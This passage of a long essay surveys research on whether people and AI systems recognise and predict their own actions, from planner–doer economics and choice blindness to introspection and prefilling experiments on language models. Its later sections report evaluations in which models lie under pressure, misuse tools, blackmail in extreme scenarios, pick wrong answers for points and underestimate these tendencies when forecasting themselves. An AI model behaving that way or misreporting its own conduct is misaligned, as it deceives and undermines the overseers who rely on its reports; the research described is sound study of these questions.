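The original study explains the gap between forecast and behaviour by physical arousal rather than vanity. Sweat and heart measurements showed that people facing the real temptation were more aroused, and this arousal statistically accounted for the gap. Someone who imagines the task calmly leaves out of the forecast a reaction that will affect what they do.

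Making a forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, Sherman (1980) asked people whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity if someone asked them to, and about 48% said yes. When a caller later made the request, 31% of those who had made a forecast agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. The forecast was 17 points too high for the first group and 44 points too high for the second, as one would expect if forecasting moved behaviour partway towards making the forecast come true. The daffodil figures may therefore understate the error, because Dunning's team checked the purchases of students who had already made forecasts, and students who had made none might have bought fewer.

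It is uncertain how far Sherman's effect extends. Greenwald and colleagues (1987) found that asking students whether they expected to vote raised turnout, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich (*Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*, 2003) found no clear effect in a larger experiment.

### The planner and the doer

Economists have a model that quantifies the gap between the effort people predict they will make and the effort they actually make. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided a person into a planner, who cares about the long run, and a doer, who acts now. In a common version of the model, the person has present bias, meaning they give every later cost and benefit a weight β below 1 relative to immediate ones.

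Take a task that costs 10 when the person does it and pays 15 later, with β = 0.6. A week ahead, both the cost and the payment lie in the future, so the task is worth

0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3,

and the person plans to do it. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and only the payment gets the lower weight:

0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1.

The person doesn't do it. To forecast this, the planner needs to know the weight the doer will use. Economists call the planner sophisticated if it knows this weight, naive if it assumes a weight of 1, and partially naive if it assumes a weight between the true one and 1.

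| Weight the planner assumes | Value the planner expects on the day | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 − 10 = 5 | Does the task |
| 0.8 | 12 − 10 = 2 | Does the task |
| 0.6 | 9 − 10 = −1 | Doesn't do it |

Any assumed weight above two thirds gives the wrong forecast for this task. All three planners correctly forecast that the person will do a task that costs 5, so a record of easy tasks wouldn't show which planner was right. With a payment of 15, the naive planner is wrong when the cost is between 9 and 15, and the planner who assumes 0.8 is wrong when it is between 9 and 12.

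A nearly correct belief can be the most expensive. Suppose the planner assumes a weight of 0.65 and expects the task to be worth 9.75 − 10 = −0.25 on the day. To make sure the task gets done, the planner arranges an immediate fine of 0.5 for skipping it. But the task is really worth −1 to the doer, who skips it and pays the fine. A naive planner would also have skipped the task, but would have paid no fine.

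*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measured present bias and people's awareness of it. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates arrived. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Estimates for individuals imply that they understood only 9–18% of their present bias. By that measure, the typical participant expected their future β to be about 0.97 or 0.98.

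The experiment used work instead of money because people who can borrow or save don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so their choices between payments may reveal little about impatience. In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had already used real effort to test whether people revise their plans.

A later online experiment by Cerrone and coauthors (2026) found much more self-knowledge. Participants had predicted that they would choose 10% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and they chose 14% fewer, so they foresaw roughly 70% of the drop. Cerrone and coauthors also argue that earlier estimates, including Augenblick and Rabin's, could be biased because they rely on the assumption that people are equally aware of their impatience about money and about effort. In both experiments, people underestimated the change, but the size of the underestimate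 is still in dispute.

### What a planner can learn about the doer

A common model of partial naivety makes the planner certain of one wrong weight, so the planner never learns about the doer, even though one would expect it to eventually. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, instead makes the planner uncertain at first and examines what it learns from experience.

In his simplest case, a person decides every day whether to do something worthwhile, such as exercise. The planner first chooses between committing to it and leaving the doer free. The doer then learns how burdensome the activity would be that day and, if left free, decides whether to do it. The planner sees what the doer did but not how burdensome the activity was.

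With invented figures, let exercise be worth 75 and let its cost fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal chance. A planner who commits to exercising every day gets 75 − 50 = 25 on average. A doer who resists temptation exercises whenever the cost is below 75, which gives

0.75 × (75 − 37.5) ≈ 28.1.

A tempted doer counts the benefit as only 30 and exercises whenever the cost is below that, which gives

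0.3 × (75 − 15) = 18.

The planner should therefore leave the first doer free and commit the second. A planner who considers only today's payoff will leave the doer free if the probability that the doer is the resisting type is above about 0.69.

Suppose the doer resists temptation, and the planner initially gives this a probability of 0.8. On the first day the cost is 90, and the doer sensibly stays at home. A resisting doer skips 25% of days and a tempted one skips 70%, so the planner's odds that the doer resists fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 0.59. The planner then commits. From then on the person exercises every day whatever the doer is like, so the planner learns nothing more and never drops the unnecessary commitment.

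The opposite mistake, wrongly trusting a tempted doer, corrects itself because the planner leaves the doer free and keeps seeing how often it gives in. Ali proves that such a planner will almost surely commit in the end. Excessive commitment, however, can last forever. A more patient planner will put up with more bad days before committing, because it values what it can learn from tomorrow's choices, but any planner who isn't perfectly patient may still give up on a good doer, like the swimmer who stayed on the island.

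Ali's solution is a commitment that leaves the doer some freedom. The planner might pay a deposit of 33.75 each day and get 45 back for exercising. A tempted doer then exercises whenever the cost is below 30 + 45 = 75, as the planner would want. The refunds average 0.75 × 45 = 33.75, so the planner breaks even on average. The planner can also still learn from the doer's behaviour. A resisting doer under the same contract would exercise at any cost, so a single skipped day would prove that the doer was the tempted type.

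Ali's general condition is that the planner can fully commit the types of doer that need it while leaving some freedom to those that don't. Savings accounts with restricted withdrawals can meet this condition because they set a minimum and the planner can still see a disciplined doer save more. Adding options isn't enough by itself. In one of Ali's examples, a new mild incentive makes freedom the best policy for the least tempted doers. The strong incentive that suits moderately tempted doers would also force the least tempted to act every time, so a planner who mistakes a least tempted doer for a moderately tempted one may never discover the mistake.

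People can also create commitments within their own minds. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who kept himself awake while working on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He remarked that such tricks work only after the parts of a mind have learned one another's dispositions.

Ali's planner updates its beliefs correctly, gives the doer's true type some probability from the start, and faces a doer who never changes. A real planner may treat bad days as exceptions, as the robot's module treated the hologram shots, and then optimism can last too. Augenblick and Rabin's participants still misjudged themselves in a seven-week study. This is consistent with Ali's result, which concerns the long run. He expects learning to be slow when people must learn an activity's costs and benefits as well as their own temptation.

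### Whether false ownership causes the false forecasts

People take credit for choices they didn't make, and they mispredict what they will do. To show that the first error causes the second, an experimenter would have to change what people believe they chose and then compare their predictions with their behaviour.

Studies of choice blindness, in which researchers mislead people about their own choices, provide related evidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had people choose between the same pairs of faces twice. When the researchers had secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one after the first choice, people were more likely to choose the originally rejected face the second time. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some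 of people's answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals, and their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had also asked to argue for the answers.

False beliefs about past choices therefore affect later behaviour, which complicates the argument. Someone who wrongly believes they chose the woman with dark hair would presumably predict choosing her again, and the false belief makes that prediction more likely to come true. In effect, the modelling part trains the acting part. These studies measured people's later choices and attitudes, but not whether people predicted them correctly.

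Wilson and LaFleur (1995), in *Knowing What You'll Do*, tested a different link by asking students to predict how they would behave towards someone they knew. Some students first wrote down reasons why they might or might not act that way. Thinking about reasons changed the predictions more than it changed the behaviour, so the predictions became less accurate. This is good evidence that forecasting from reasons, the last step of the robot's mistake, can mislead. But the reasons concerned future actions, and nobody had given the students a false belief about a past one.

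People can mispredict their own performance even when they remember their past performance accurately. *Unskilled and optimistic* followed competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and learned the true result afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting better results than they got. Dunning describes something similar in students, who base forecasts of their own exam marks on the mark they are aiming for but base forecasts of other students' marks on past results. Both groups have an adequate record of past results but give it too little weight when they predict their own.

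A direct test could add one question to the choice-blindness experiment. After a switch, researchers would ask half the participants which face they would choose if they saw the pair again, and later show the pair to everyone. Participants who hadn't had a switch would provide the normal rate of forecasting error, and comparing participants who made a forecast with those who didn't would show whether forecasting changed the choice. If people forecast the switched face in 80% of cases but chose it in 55%, and forecasts without a switch were accurate, mistaking that face for their original choice would have caused the error. If both figures were 55%, the mistake would have changed what people wanted, but they would still have been able to predict it.

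## Which actions artificial systems recognise as their own

Researchers can find out what an artificial system relies on when it treats an action as its own, because they can alter both the record of the action and the internal states that came before it. With people, an experimenter can swap the photograph someone chose for another, but can't easily alter the process that led to the choice.

An artificial system can recognise an action as its own, infer from the record that the action was probably its own, or act consistently with the record without settling whose action it was. Similarly, someone who finds an unsigned note on the fridge that reads "buy milk" may remember writing it, conclude from the handwriting that they wrote it, or buy milk without wondering who wrote it. Only recognition requires privileged access, which is information about oneself that an outside observer with the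 same behavioural record lacks.

### A robot with two controllers

In *Towards Self-reflecting Machines*, Zagal and Lipson (2009) described a robot much like Alexander's, but with a more useful modelling part. Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* explains how it worked. One controller earned rewards for chasing dots of blue light and avoiding red ones. A second controller modelled how the first behaved and whether it was succeeding. When the researchers reversed the rewards, the second controller filtered the sensory data so that red dots looked blue and blue dots looked red. The robot adapted after four to ten physical trials, whereas the usual evolutionary methods would have needed thousands.

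The second controller in effect gave the first a colour-inverting lens like the one that spoiled the aim of Alexander's robot, but here the lens solved the problem. This worked because the second controller modelled the first as chasing whatever looked blue. If it had modelled the first as seeking reward, it would have expected the first to switch to red dots by itself.

The designers had connected the second controller to the first, so it didn't have to work out whose behaviour it was modelling. Lipson's team also had one robot watch another move in an erratic spiral towards a light, and the observer learned to predict the path well enough to lay a trap. The abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science presents modelling oneself and modelling other machines as similar abilities. The two-controller robot therefore shows inference from behaviour, but not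 that a machine can tell its own behaviour from another's.

Most other self-modelling robots model their bodies. Lipson's starfish-shaped robot of 2006 started with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together. It moved, compared the results with simulations, and worked out a way to walk. When the researchers removed a leg, it revised its self-model and learned to walk without the leg. The self-model sometimes included limbs the robot didn't have, which Lipson compared to phantom limb syndrome. Quanta Magazine's *Hod Lipson Is Building Self-Aware Robots* (2019) describes a later robot arm that learned its self-model from scratch and used it to put balls in a cup and write letters with a marker, without training for either task. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites research on learned body models from 2023 and 2024.

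A body model predicts what will happen if the acting part issues a command, but not which command it will issue. Alexander's robot could have a perfect model of its turret and still mispredict whether it would fire at the hologram. After the 2019 work on the arm, Columbia Engineering reported that the researchers were moving on to study whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies.

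### The encoding gap

A system can also use its actions to predict what it will observe without keeping a record that it acted. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, reports this in a very small recurrent neural network with an internal state of 192 numbers that carries over between steps. The network receives four wavy, noisy signals and predicts their next values. Each action adds twice its value to one signal and doesn't affect the other three.

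Ye measures how much information about the action helps by comparing two predictors that both read the network's state. One also receives the action. The agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

A = Err_world − Err_self,

where Err_self is the error of the predictor that receives the action and Err_world is the error of the one that doesn't. For illustration, suppose the action is +1 or −1 at random and everything else about the signal is predictable. The action moves the signal by 2 in one direction or the other. The predictor without the action can do no better than guess the middle, so its squared error is 4. The other predictor makes no error, and the agency gain is 4.

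If the action were always +1, the predictor that is given the action and the one that isn't would both learn to add 2, so knowing the action would bring no gain even though the action still moved the signal. Ye ran into this problem when training the network's policy directly with two gradient methods. Under both, the policy settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared. Ye solved the problem by comparing four candidate actions at each step and carrying out the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. Over five runs, the predictor given the action then had an error 84% lower on average than the other predictor.

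A positive agency gain doesn't show that the system recognises an action as its own. The gain would be just as large if somebody else pushed the signal and the predictor received a copy of their pushes. Ye also tested whether the predictor depends on the action by replacing its action input with zero while the real action continued to affect the signal. In one run with a trained policy, the prediction error rose about 17-fold. This confirms that the predictor uses the action, but the error would also rise if the pushes it normally received were someone else's.

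To look for a record of the network's past actions, Ye alternated bursts of action with quiet periods and trained the network to distinguish three conditions: acting now, having acted within the last 50 steps, and having been quiet for longer. A separate readout, used to identify the condition from the network's state, detected only 12.3% of the steps that came shortly after a burst. Making the action stronger raised this by 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex readout did worse. Ye calls this difference between using an action and holding a readable record of it the encoding gap.

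Adding one input largely closed the gap. The input was a running trace of the size of recent actions,

τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t − 1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|.

After a long burst of actions of size 1, the trace is close to 1. It falls to about 0.60 ten steps after the burst ends and to 0.08 after fifty. With the trace as input, the readout detected 56.5% of the steps that came shortly after a burst.

The network didn't build a record of actions for itself, although training pushed it to. This result is more informative than the network's ability to hold a record it was given, which isn't surprising. But both experiments used random actions supplied from outside, so the trace recorded that actions had happened, not that the network had chosen them.

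Ye did let the network choose its actions in a later experiment, with training in three stages:

| Stage | Steps | Actions | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Random | The network learns to predict |
| 2 | 60,000 | Random | Prediction training continues at a tenth of the learning rate |
| 3 | 60,000 | From the network's policy | The policy learns too |

The readout then detected 66.3% of the steps after a burst. When the policy and the predictors learned at the same time, the figure ranged from 21.5% to 60.5% depending on the learning rate. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 66.3% and 60.5% could be due to chance.

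Ye's strongest claim is that a network keeps a record of its own action only if the record helps it predict. Ye trained one network whose actions depended on its state and another whose actions were replaced by noise with similar statistics. With the training signal on, a readout of whether the network was acting was about 95% accurate for the first network and 92% for the second. Ye then removed the signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy stayed at 94.9% for the first network and fell to 53.9%, near chance, for the second.

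The explanation for this striking difference is doubtful. Ye froze all the weights during those 5,000 steps, so neither network could learn to keep a useful record or discard a useless one. Ye also notes that the network's current observations still show whether it is acting now. In a test of the harder question of whether it had acted recently, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% without the training signal.

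In all these experiments, the judgement comes from the researcher's readout, and the network never reports or uses that judgement. The experiments show when a record of action is available, which recognition would need, but they don't show recognition. When Ye tested whether the network could detect a second agent acting on the same signal, the network detected fewer than 3% of that agent's recent actions.

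### Words placed in a model's mouth

Developers can write part of a language model's reply for it, a technique called prefilling, and the model then continues as though the words were its own. Lindsey (2026) used prefilling in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether Claude models can tell which words they meant to say.

In Lindsey's experiment, a model reads a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and has to give the first word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in an unrelated answer for the model, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically say it was an accident. Any reader of the conversation could conclude the same, because "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence, so these denials require only inference from the text.

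Lindsey then changed the model's internal states without changing the text. He recorded the activity inside the network when someone asked it about bread, and subtracted the average activity for a hundred other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He added this pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before it reached the placed answer. The model became more likely to say that it had meant "bread", and it sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind, much as people do in choice-blindness experiments.

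He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using another model to judge whether each answer disowned the word. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Adding the pattern for some other word tested whether any disturbance would do. The effect depended on the pattern matching the placed word.
- Adding the right pattern only after the placed word, during the question about it, didn't have a similar effect.
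- Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the added pattern hadn't simply overwritten what it read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many of the others. In Opus 4.1, it worked best just over halfway through the network's layers.

The visible conversation was the same with and without the added pattern, so an observer who had only the text could not have predicted the change in the model's answer. The model was using information about its earlier states, and recognition requires that kind of access. In this case, the information led to an error, because the model's answer treated a word that Lindsey had chosen as the model's own.

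It is less certain that the model was consulting an earlier *intention*. Lindsey describes two extremes: the model could work out again from the text what it would have said, as hardened AIXI does with its past choices, or it could check the word against a prediction it had already made. He thinks the results favour the second, but allows that the model could be doing something in between. The added pattern may instead have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, since it could interpret the same words differently. One test would be to attribute the reply to another speaker and ask the model whether that speaker had meant it. If the pattern changed that answer too, it would be affecting the meaning of the sentence more than the model's view of its own intentions.

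A model that identifies its own words by checking how likely it was to produce them will also accept words inserted into its output if it might well have produced them. This mistake is often harmless for forecasting, because the inserted words fit the model's policy. Altering the model's internal states is more dangerous, because it leads the model to accept as its own a word that its policy would almost never have produced.

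In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. It did best when the thought was inserted about two thirds of the way through the network, where adding patterns had not been effective in the placed-word test. The two tests probably rely on different mechanisms, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

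Researchers have also asked models to recognise longer passages of their own writing. Lindsey cites a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models had some ability to do this, and one by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose whichever answer seemed best. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models by asking them, after a conversation, whether someone had tampered with their earlier replies. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on genuine and tampered conversations, so a model that always claims the text as its own scores 50%.

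The wording of the question affects what a correct answer means. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply, and asks it to look for sudden changes of style. A careful outside reader could look for those too. To show recognition, the model would have to do better than such a reader, or its answer would have to change when its internal states changed and the text stayed the same.

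### Training a model to report its internal states

Lindsey studied an ability that the models had acquired without being trained for it. Geiping instead trained models to report on their internal workings and called the result proprioception, after the sense that tells people where their limbs are.

His main example comes from models that divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. He asks the model, for example, which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. Nobody can work out the answer from the conversation, but anyone with access to the network can check it. He also asks about the model's predictions for the next word, or what it would have predicted if the calculation had stopped at an earlier layer.

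Training changes the model, so an answer that was correct earlier may become wrong. Geiping therefore takes each correct answer from the same run of the network that he uses for training. A model trained on stored answers would be learning about an earlier version of itself, and could improve only by using clues in the text. He also gives less weight to questions that the model could answer from the word alone.

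The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, after training on each family of questions. The lookup baseline answers each question with the most common training answer for the same word and kind of question.

| Question | Lookup baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which word did you think likeliest, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
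| How uncertain was your prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What probability did you give the word that followed? | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| What share of the weight went to the leading expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| At which layer did your prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The model learned some kinds of report well and others hardly at all. On the question about the highest-ranked expert, it was right in 44.7% of the cases where the lookup baseline was wrong, so it had learned more than which words go with which experts.

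An observer who used the whole conversation might do much better than a lookup table. To establish privileged access, someone would need to train a second model to answer the same questions about the first model from the first model's text, and show that the second did worse than the first.

Two of Geiping's other tests better separate internal information from clues in the text. When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can decide which one the network uses, even though the text is identical. The trained model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had been used. In the other test, Geiping forced the network to use experts it would not otherwise have used. The model's reports remained more accurate than chance in most conditions, but not when a randomly selected expert replaced the highest-ranked one. These are hard tests, since changing the experts can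 also damage the machinery that produces the report. Still, the model failed in the two cases where the text was least informative. This suggests that it had learned to reconstruct what its network would normally do, and had at best a limited ability to observe what the network had done on a particular occasion.

The questions cover the user's words as well as the model's, so the model can answer them without knowing who wrote what. They could still help the model recognise a placed word. If it could report that it had expected "frame" and given "bread" almost no probability, it would have good reason to disown "bread". Geiping didn't test this use.

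The training also did not clearly improve the model's predictions of its own behaviour. The model scored 41.3% on a self-prediction test before training, and the versions that completed both stages scored between 38.4% and 39.9%. The version trained on questions about its next-word predictions began to report inserted thoughts. It detected 20.6% of them, but it also reported an inserted thought in 34.9% of the trials that had none.

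### An essay written by apparent choice

A system may change its later behaviour to fit an action even if it does not recognise the action as its own. Psychologists study this in people by gently steering them into writing an essay against their own views, then measuring whether their views have moved towards the essay's position. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) traces this procedure to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions.

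In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in two preregistered studies. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion moved in the direction of the essay, and the shift was much larger when the instructions gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers interpret this as a functional analogue of human selfhood, but caution that it is unclear how closely the model's behaviour reflects the way people change their attitudes.

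One objection is that the model has the essay in its context when it gives its opinion. A model that continues text consistently will tend to speak well of Putin after a flattering essay, whoever wrote it. The running-total experiment was hard to interpret for the same reason.

The effect of choice is harder to explain as simple continuation, but it may not require a self either. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one they had to write. A model that has learned how writers behave could therefore predict a more favourable opinion after a freely chosen essay, as it would for any other person in the text. The model would be inferring the opinion from the conversation, as when a model builds on its own guess of "Maxwell".

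The results therefore show that GPT-4o stays consistent with the essay, and perhaps that it infers something about the essay's author, but not that it recognises the essay as its own. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by placing another writer's essay in GPT-4o's turn, with the same wording about choice. If the model's opinion shifted just as much, having produced the essay would make no difference. They could also show the whole conversation to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's and ask what the writer thinks of Putin. If the answer matched, a reader's inference would be enough to explain the shift.

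Whatever its cause, the shift affects self-prediction. If the model used the essay to forecast its opinion of Putin, the forecast might be right because the essay had also changed that opinion, just as people's political opinions changed after researchers secretly reversed their answers. The forecast could then fail in a new conversation without the essay.

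## How well language models predict their own behaviour

In most tests of self-prediction, researchers ask a language model what it would do in a situation, and put it in that situation in a separate conversation. The model doesn't see its forecast when it acts, so the forecast can't affect its behaviour in the way that GPT-4o's essay on Putin may have affected its opinion. The same network produces both the forecast and the behaviour. Its acting part is the process that runs when it faces the situation, and its modelling part is the process that runs when someone asks it about the situation. The two processes use the same weights, but they start from different text and may use different information.

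### What a test has to compare

Suppose a model sometimes abandons a correct answer because a user insists it is wrong. In this invented example, it does so on 10% of maths questions, 30% of history questions and 50% of law questions, but it forecasts 5%, 15% and 25%. Each forecast is half the true rate, so the correlation between forecasts and rates is 1. The high correlation means that the model can tell in which subjects it is more likely to give in. Its average forecast is 15% and the average rate is 30%, which shows that it underestimates how often it gives in.

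Suppose a second model gives in on 20%, 35% and 50% of the same questions. The first model's forecasts correlate perfectly with these rates too, so they may reflect only the general fact that AI systems are less sure of law than of maths. To check, researchers need to compare the self-forecast with another model's forecast of the first model, made from the same information, and with the first model's answer to the same question about AI systems in general. If either predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the self-forecast does, privileged access isn't needed to explain the result.

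A tie between a model with access to itself and a model without it is informative only where models behave differently. If every AI system gave in most often on questions about law, a model with perfect access to itself would rank the subjects the same way as a model with no access.

### Training a model to predict itself

Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

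Binder and colleagues asked models about imagined prompts, such as "Suppose you were asked to continue this number sequence. Would your answer be even or odd?" They asked for a property of the answer because, if asked for the answer itself, a model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and respond to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. One way to succeed would be to work out the answer internally and then its property, which the researchers call self-simulation.

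Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% when it predicted the same properties of its behaviour on new sets of tasks. For example, a model might practise predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be tested on predicting the second character of its completions for lists of animals.

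Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though both models had been trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers took a model trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without any questions about itself. Its self-predictions followed the new behaviour. If it had relied on a stored description of its habits, its predictions would have kept matching the old behaviour, so this result suggests some link between its predictions and the process that produces its behaviour. But models failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and self-prediction training didn't help them on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

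### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can because the predictor and the model being predicted handle text alike, just as a person may predict a sibling better than a stranger can. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with very similar ones, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

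They tested 21 openly available models on grammar, with no extra training. Take the invented pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences,

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Researchers measure a model's reported preference by asking it which sentence is better English and seeing how strongly it favours one answer. If the model has privileged access to its own preferences, its reported preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

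The more alike two models were, the better one's reports matched the other's probabilities, with no detectable further improvement when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. The models judged grammar well whether measured by their reports or their probabilities, so they could understand the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

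*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results. Comparing a model with a near-twin is also such a demanding test that it can hide real access. Suppose two models give the same answer to 95% of questions, and each can simulate itself perfectly. The first predicts itself with 100% accuracy, while the second, by consulting its own answers, predicts the first with 95% accuracy. Complete access then gives an advantage of only five points, which noisy data could easily hide.

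The two studies are consistent, because Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But the near-twin comparison weakens the inference from Llama's 17-point advantage. A stronger test would be to train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour and measure how much of the advantage remained.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict behaviour like lying under pressure, which is very different from predicting the second character of an answer. Seven of their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, giving in to pushback, accuracy on exam questions, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misuse of tools, lying, and extreme scenarios involving acts such as blackmail. The other two are set at an airline service desk and measure how often a model broke company policy and how often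 it passed the customer to a human.

Researchers tested six small and medium-sized models, as well as three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without reasoning. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as questions from different academic subjects. They measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition, then correlated those rates with the model's forecasts. A model that gave the same forecast for every condition scored zero.

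| Information given | Forecast of own behaviour | Comparison forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about capable AI agents in general) |
| The model's own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about capable AI agents in general) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of other models' forecasts of themselves) |

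Forecasts improved when models had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so removing the self from the question did not make the forecasts measurably worse. The 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison scores one model's forecasts against its own behaviour, where the correlation was 0.27, and against other models' behaviour, where it was 0.25.

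There was something about individual models to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour doesn't explain as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The tie on exam accuracy therefore means little. The airline test should be the best place to find self-knowledge, but it has only seven conditions and the forecaster sees only the start of a long interaction. Demographic bias is the more useful case. The decisions are single answers, the model-specific share is about 0.76, and forecasts scored 0.26 whether the question was about the model or about AI agents in general.

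After the researchers removed whatever other models' behaviour could predict, self-forecasts made from the test items still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with behaviour. The remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge, or from a way of reading the items that the other models did not share.

A side experiment on exam questions suggests how such a trace can arise. When the researchers asked a model to predict a different, named model, its forecasts fitted its own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the processing the model would use to answer it, and this affects the forecast whichever model it is about, so the model draws on information about itself without treating it as such. These figures come from the data the researchers used to develop their methods, and a related self-advantage on the same evaluation nearly vanished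 in the final test.

### "Would you?" and "how often?"

Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, reliably changed the rates they forecast. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they could see the test items, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

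Many of the low forecasts were exactly zero. In 27% of paired answers to the same item, the model gave zero for the question about itself and a higher figure for the general question. The reverse happened in 3%. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency. The models seem to treat the question of what they will do as the question of what to do, which Moran considers normal for people, and so, like the robot's module, they forecast the choice they have reason to make.

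Describing the behaviour more explicitly made the models' self-predictions worse. In the test where wrong answers earned more points, a Gemini model's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to zero when the wording made clear that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

A model might have accurate information about its behaviour and withhold it. To test this, the researchers used a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which the respondent reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing the totals with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of how often the model would engage in it. These estimates had zero correlation with behaviour. The researchers also tried a question in slang that added "models do this all the time". It got informative answers about misuse from one model, with a correlation of 0.47, but not from the others.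 Withholding therefore doesn't explain the general failure, although the researchers can't rule out that a model misreports itself consistently in every format.

In one evaluation, which used extreme scenarios, running each model on newly written stand-ins predicted its behaviour much better than asking it to read the real scenarios and forecast its own conduct. The first method scored 0.56 and the second 0.18. Across all nine evaluations, however, the stand-ins averaged only 0.14.

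### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found almost no difference in how well larger and smaller models described themselves on the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison of sizes. The larger models' direct forecasts scored 0.02 higher, but the 95% interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. When the models could see the test items, the larger ones scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. Reasoning before the forecast helped two of the three larger models, but it helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general.

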